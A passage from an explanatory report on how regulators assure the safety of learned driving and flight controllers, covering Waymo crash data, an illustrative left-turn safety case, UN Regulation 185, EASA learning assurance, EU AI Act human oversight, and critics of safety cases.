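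The record also covers only certain roads. Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways because its cars have driven too little on them so far to compare. Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), an Albanian news report, says that Waymo recalled cars in June 2026 because they could enter roads closed for construction, and that California barred them from its freeways in November after such cases. The hundreds of millions of miles driven on city streets had not measured that risk. They also don't cover driving in snow, since none of the five areas gets much of it.

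Independent evidence takes even longer to appear. The study Teoh and colleagues published in July 2026 covers crashes only through the end of 2024. Between then and publication, Waymo drove more than four times as many miles as the study covered. Teoh and colleagues consider reading every crash description unsustainable as fleets grow, and want NHTSA to require operators to report monthly mileage by location, with supervised and driverless miles listed separately. That would shorten the delay and allow researchers to include other operators in the comparison.

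Even perfect crash reporting would come only after the public had been exposed to the risk. Waymo defends early deployment by citing a RAND modelling study, which found that releasing a system only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for a much better one. The argument works if the first system is safer, and the operator has to establish that before there are any driverless miles to count. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and both NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating. In the crash statistics, this is one more pedestrian injury, consistent with an excellent average. Whether the car should have been driving more slowly past a school is a design question that could have been asked and tested before the crash.

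## Safety cases and the new rules for learned systems

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Regulators now want them for driverless cars, because no single proof, test or crash record is enough to justify removing the driver. The manufacturer has to combine the available evidence and explain why the remaining uncertainty is acceptable.

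### A safety case for one left turn

The following invented case covers one manoeuvre, a left turn across oncoming traffic at a junction without a green arrow. The speed limit is 50 km/h, and traffic drives on the right.

The manufacturer claims that the car causes a collision in at most one such turn in a million. It argues that a collision requires two errors. The learned controller must start turning when an oncoming vehicle is too close, and a runtime monitor with its own radar must fail to stop the turn.

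The evidence comes from two sets of tests. In 30,000 approaches the controller never started an unsafe turn, which at 95% confidence puts its error rate below one in 10,000. In another 300 tests, engineers made the controller issue an unsafe command, and the monitor blocked every one, which puts its miss rate below one in 100 at the same confidence. Multiplying the two limits gives the claimed rate of 10⁻⁶, but the confidence that both limits hold is only about 90%.

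The argument also depends on assumptions. The turn takes five seconds and the designers want two to spare, so the nearest oncoming vehicle must be at least seven seconds away. They assume no vehicle approaches faster than 80 km/h. At that speed a vehicle covers 156 metres in seven seconds, so the car must be able to detect vehicles at that distance. The multiplication also assumes the controller and the monitor fail independently.

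A good safety case also records the reasons to doubt it:

| Doubt | What it would mean | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain may affect the camera and the radar together | If 5% of the controller's errors also blind the monitor, the collision rate is six times the claim | Test both in heavy rain, or exclude it from the operating domain |
| Only 1% of the test approaches involved motorcycles | 300 clean approaches show only that the error rate with motorcycles is below one in 100 | Stage more approaches with motorcycles |
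| Some drivers may exceed 80 km/h | At 120 km/h, a vehicle 156 metres away arrives in 4.7 seconds, before the turn is complete | Measure speeds at the junctions |
| A parked lorry may hide the oncoming lane | The car cannot tell whether the road is clear | Make the car wait until it can see far enough |

Some of these responses produce more evidence, while others change the car or restrict where it operates. An assessor who sees only the claim and the two test results would have no reason to ask for any of them.

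HORIBA MIRA (2023), a vehicle engineering company, points out that some parts of a safety case, such as a review of the hazardous stretches of a route, are specific to one place. It recommends doing much of the full-system testing on the route itself. The speed assumption in the left-turn case is also local, so the manufacturer would have to recheck it in each new city, even if the software stayed the same.

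UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, covers safety cases for autonomous products. It gives long lists of hazards and pitfalls for developers to address, but sets no pass mark for driving. It also requires independent assessment and indicators that show, once the product is in service, whether the safety argument still holds. For the left turn, one indicator could be the share of oncoming vehicles that exceed 80 km/h. If the safety case assumed one in 100,000 but the share turned out to be one in 1,000, the manufacturer could correct the design before anyone crashed. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification from the International Organization for Standardization, covers the machine-learning parts of road vehicles, including their data and the argument that they are safe enough.

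Near misses and risky behaviour can also serve as indicators. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises papers on international vehicle rules, describes a European Commission test of two such measures on records of ordinary driving that included 1,402 crashes. When comparing a crash with a stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead would correctly rate the crash as riskier about 88% of the time, and the time to collision would do so about 83% of the time. But normal driving is so much more common than crashing that most warnings from either measure would be false.

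### What replaces the driver in the UN rules

Rules for driver-assistance systems can rely on the driver. The UN rules, available on EUR-Lex, allow for automation that may not comply with every country's traffic laws, on the assumption that the driver's involvement compensates. They also warn that drivers supervise a system less as it improves.

On June 24, 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that require type approval. About 60 countries recognize one another's approvals under a shared arrangement, according to The Japan News' *U.N. Plans to Set Safety Regulation Standards on Automated Driving* (2026). Global Technical Regulation No. 26 covers the same subjects under a separate agreement that includes the United States, where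 manufacturers self-certify.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a treaty notice of July 30, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News had expected this process to take about a month.

The global regulation does not bind manufacturers until a country puts it into national law. A country that decides it can't do so must notify the forum and explain why, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not adopt the text, and notes that US law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance,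 which may include chapters on safety cases and remote assistance. The agency is taking comments until July 2027.

Both sets of rules rely more on management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained this in a session reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The performance requirements for an automated driving system (ADS) are written in words, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision".

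The manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from development until the last car leaves service. Internal and independent external auditors check it regularly. The manufacturer must also test the car in simulation, on a track and on public roads. El Comercio's *Autos sin conductor*, a Peruvian news report, explains that under the rules, none of the three is enough on its own.

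Simulation counts as evidence only if the manufacturer shows that the simulator is accurate enough to support the claim. The authority may ask for demonstrations or more tests. The delivery robot described earlier shows why the simulator's accuracy matters.

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the fleet, investigate incidents that affect safety and report them to the authority. Each car also carries a recorder for data about automated driving. Together, these duties have to replace what a human monitor would do, but the first version of the rules leaves several questions open:

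| Task of a human monitor | What the rules provide instead | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that conditions are too difficult | The system may operate only within its operating domain | A common vocabulary for describing the domain |
| Take over after a fault | The system brings the car to a state of lower risk, such as a safe stop | What the manufacturer and the car must do after the stop |
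| Help when the system is uncertain | No detailed provisions on remote assistance | What the car does if expected help does not arrive |
| Explain what happened | Recorded data and incident reports | How to trace the cause when one network does everything |

Two of these gaps have already caused problems on the road, when the Cruise car drove on after its first stop and when Waymo's cars waited for answers during the power cut. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a British paper from October 2026 proposes considering requirements for how a system behaves when remote support fails, and that the drafting group expects at least two rounds of amendments in the next phase of its work.

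The question about causes is hardest to answer for end-to-end systems, in which a single learned model does everything from perception to choosing the manoeuvre. Japan has proposed that the group first identify the problems these systems raise, such as limited insight into decisions and results that testers cannot reproduce, and then consider special requirements. Engineers also cannot test the perception and prove the braking separately if the model has no separate output for the distance to an obstacle.

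Some automated driving systems still rely on a person to take over at the edge of the operating domain. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) want the car to check that this person is looking in the right places, is in a position to operate the controls and has responded appropriately. They also propose that the car hand over gradually and take back full control if the person is not driving safely. These proposals fit the test-track results, in which drivers with their eyes on the road still hit the obstacle.

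### Who counts as a careful driver?

*Automated Vehicles* (2026), the UK Department for Transport's consultation on the British safety standard, quotes the main benchmark in Regulation 185. The system's safety must, "as a general concept", be "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The difficulty is deciding how such a driver would have acted.

Britain proposed wording on this for the guidance accompanying the rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), manufacturers would explain how they apply the benchmark and could use either a reference driver or a list of behaviours.

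A reference driver is a model of how a careful person responds. Testers put the model and the car in the same situation, and the car should avoid every collision that the model avoids. Suppose the model takes 1.2 seconds to start braking, and a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 16 metres ahead. At 50 km/h the model travels 16.7 metres in that time, so it hits the pedestrian at full speed. The test then counts the collision as unavoidable, and a car that also hits the pedestrian passes.

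At 30 km/h the same model stops in 15 metres. Many careful drivers would have slowed down as they approached the van, but a model that only reacts to emergencies leaves this out. The two driver models in an earlier UN regulation on automated lane keeping have the same weakness, because they either do nothing or brake fully.

A list of behaviours can include anticipation. For example, the Department for Transport's ten draft principles include predicting hazards and adapting to road and weather conditions. To assess automated lane keeping, the Dutch approval authority, RDW, is considering comparing the system with a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

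The Department for Transport reasons that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will collectively be as safe as careful drivers. This is reasonable for people, because someone who slows down for a child during a driving test is unlikely to ignore one in the next street. A learned controller may ignore the second child if that street differs from its training data in a way that a person would not notice. The listed behaviours therefore need to be tested across the whole operating domain, and the list cannot replace evidence about rare errors.

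People also disagree about whether the benchmark is high enough. In an earlier British consultation, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some critics thought it was too low for machines that don't get tired or drunk. ETSC, commenting on a draft EU rule, wanted manufacturers to do better than the recent accident record for the same area and type of service. Industry respondents in Britain replied that nobody had defined a standard higher than "careful and competent", or shown how to measure one.

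The Department sided with industry, partly to keep British rules in line with Regulation 185. It also pointed out that a careful driver is already better than average. But the Waymo crash comparisons it cites in support are with average drivers, so they do not show whether the cars match careful ones.

The Department rejected a numerical target, though it would be clearer, because early fleets will be too small to test it. Great Britain has about five road deaths per billion vehicle miles, so a fleet would have to drive 3 / (5 × 10⁻⁹), or 600 million, miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that it is no worse than average. That is more than twice the distance Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026. A target based on careful drivers would set a lower death rate and so require more miles. A target for injury crashes would require far fewer, but the Department expects even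 those statistics to arrive too late to inform the first authorisations.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a revised version of the British wording, under which no approach is presumed better than another and manufacturers may combine them. This lets countries with different traffic apply the same regulation. It also means two manufacturers could meet the benchmark with methods that would give different results for the same crash, as with the pedestrian behind the van.

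The guidance is still a draft and, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), will not add obligations. The forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Regulation 185 could therefore take effect more than a month before authorities agree on guidance for applying it.

### Learning assurance in aviation

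Aviation authorities have concentrated on how to show that training produced the right behaviour. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07. They build on its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), which sorts systems by how much they leave to people:

- Level 1 systems assist a person, for example by highlighting traffic on a display or suggesting a route.
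- Level 2 systems work in a team with a person. They can make decisions and carry them out, but the person monitors them and can step in.
- Level 3 systems decide and act largely by themselves. A person may intervene after an alert or, at the highest sublevel, has no part in the operation.

The proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2, so it offers no way to certify a learned controller that flies without human supervision. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

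For the systems it does cover, EASA expects designers to give the person explanations that are clear, relevant and early enough to use. The system should also indicate when its inputs leave the operating domain. This warning would help with the silent errors described earlier, but only if the person responds correctly. Relying on that response still counts as human credit and needs the same evidence as before.

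EASA's substitute for tracing code to requirements is called learning assurance. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Engineers write requirements for the model and define its own operating domain, including the range of each input.
2. They collect data and show that it covers this domain completely and in realistic proportions. They keep separate sets for training, for tuning and for the final test.
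3. They document the training, including the choice of network and its settings, so that others can examine and repeat it.
4. They test the trained model on data it has not seen, and estimate how well it generalises, meaning how well it performs on other inputs from the domain.
5. They transfer the model to the aircraft's computer and check that its behaviour has not changed.

An independent check of the data and the training accompanies these steps.

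The ten-number network from the first section would probably fail at the second step. If its operating domain extended to 200 metres above and below the assigned height, the engineers would see before training began that their flights had stayed within 50 metres of that height, covering only a quarter of the range. If they limited the domain to 50 metres, they would need a runtime monitor to detect larger deviations and a fallback controller to handle them.

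Coverage is harder to judge with more inputs. The controller in the first section has ten inputs with a hundred settings each, so a billion different examples would cover one in 100 billion of the possible combinations. Engineers must therefore decide which combinations are similar enough for one to represent many, and that decision is hard to justify for a learned controller.

Statistical bounds can support the fourth step. Suppose a frozen model makes errors on a fraction *r* of *n* independent test examples. With 95% confidence, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality puts its true error rate at no more than

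*r* + √(ln 20 / 2*n*).

With 10,000 examples, the second term is 1.2 percentage points, so a model that made errors on 1% of them could have a true error rate of up to 2.2%. Reducing that term to 0.01 percentage points would take 150 million examples. The bound applies only to inputs from the same source as the test data. If the test data came from the original flights, the ten-number network would score very well and have a tight bound despite its fault.

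Two industry bodies that set aerospace standards, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, are jointly writing a more detailed process standard, ED-324/ARP6983. An authority could accept it much as it accepts DO-178C. Work began in 2019, and the planned publication date has slipped several times. The first issue covers frozen models trained by supervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning to a later report. It would therefore not cover the learned fighter controllers on the X-62A.

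The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles but no detailed means of compliance. It separates learned AI, which is frozen, from learning AI, which continues to change in service. It favours introducing AI gradually, starting where the risk is low, and using existing aviation requirements and industry standards. It also advises against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people and companies who design and use it.

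### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act keeps the human monitor by requiring providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override the system, stop it in a safe state, and remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much.

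Article 14 applies directly to some controllers, including AI that acts as a safety component in the supply of gas or electricity. For cars and aircraft, the European Commission instead has to take the article's requirements into account when it makes the rules for those sectors, and EASA wrote its proposal partly for this purpose.

A person overseeing a learned controller that regulates pressure in a gas network sits in a control room with other work to do. Parasuraman and colleagues' participants missed failures in this situation. Instructions to pay attention may not prevent this, as the test-track crashes showed.

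Article 14 does not specify how often the overseer must succeed, and it does not itself require a trial to measure this. A provider could supply good training, a clear display and a stop button, and the overseer might still miss one dangerous error in four. The aviation rule on crew error at least leads authorities to watch several crews in a simulator. The stop button also helps only if stopping leaves the system in a safe state, which may be possible for a gas network but not for an aircraft in flight.

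The Act requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and its context, so the provider does not have to claim that a person can check every command. An overseer may notice that a controller has behaved strangely all morning and withdraw it from service, which is easier than catching one bad command within seconds. Such oversight helps protect against repeated errors, but assessors should not credit it with preventing the first one.

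The duties were to apply to listed uses such as energy supply from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. An amendment delayed these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### What critics object to

Nancy Leveson, a system safety researcher at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She prefers hazard analysis, in which engineers try to find every way the system could be unsafe. She also noted that little research had tested whether safety cases work better than other approaches.

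The best-known support for her argument is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft type had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had been undermined by a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. He also found that the safety case had understated the seriousness of the fire hazard and left many other hazards open or unclassified.

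Haddon-Cave nevertheless recommended keeping safety cases, but making them shorter and more practical and more closely involving the people who operate the equipment. Software engineers have also developed eliminative argumentation, a method in which confidence grows only as the people writing the case list reasons for doubt and rule them out. The table of doubts about the left turn is a simple version. These reforms answer part of Leveson's objection by making the search for flaws part of the case, but someone still has to think of each doubt. Someone would notice the weak evidence about motorcycles only by sorting the 30,000 approaches by type of vehicle, and the manufacturer has little incentive to do that unless an assessor asks.

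Another objection is that auditors and authorities depend on the manufacturer's data. European authorities, for example, approved Volkswagen diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers in the United States exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road. Mutual recognition adds to the concern because a manufacturer can apply to one authority and sell in many countries, so the least demanding authority could set the effective standard.

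Under the new UN rules, authorities can inspect the manufacturer's processes, demand demonstrations and run their own tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International also proposed in May 2026 that manufacturers explain the root cause of any collision involving the system during road testing before approval. Such checks are good at finding widespread problems. If the manufacturer had wrongly recorded 1% of the 30,000 left-turn approaches as safe, an authority that examined 300 random recordings would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If only one in 10,000 was wrongly recorded, the chance would fall to 3%. The left-turn claim depends on an error rate of one in 10,000, so the authority still has to trust most of the manufacturer's data for that claim.

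Critics also object that audits and records of training show how people worked, not how the car drives. A company can follow every step of learning assurance and still produce a controller with a dangerous error. Supporters of learning assurance can reply that DO-178C has the same limitation, and that aircraft software developed under it has a good record.

That record took decades to build, and it concerns code that reviewers can read. Learning assurance has no comparable history, so assessors cannot yet say what fraction of the controllers that pass it later turn out to be safe. Zhao and colleagues need such a figure for their method of reducing road testing. Authorities could eventually estimate one from the reports that manufacturers must submit under Regulation 185, by comparing the error rates claimed in each safety case with those later observed in the fleets.
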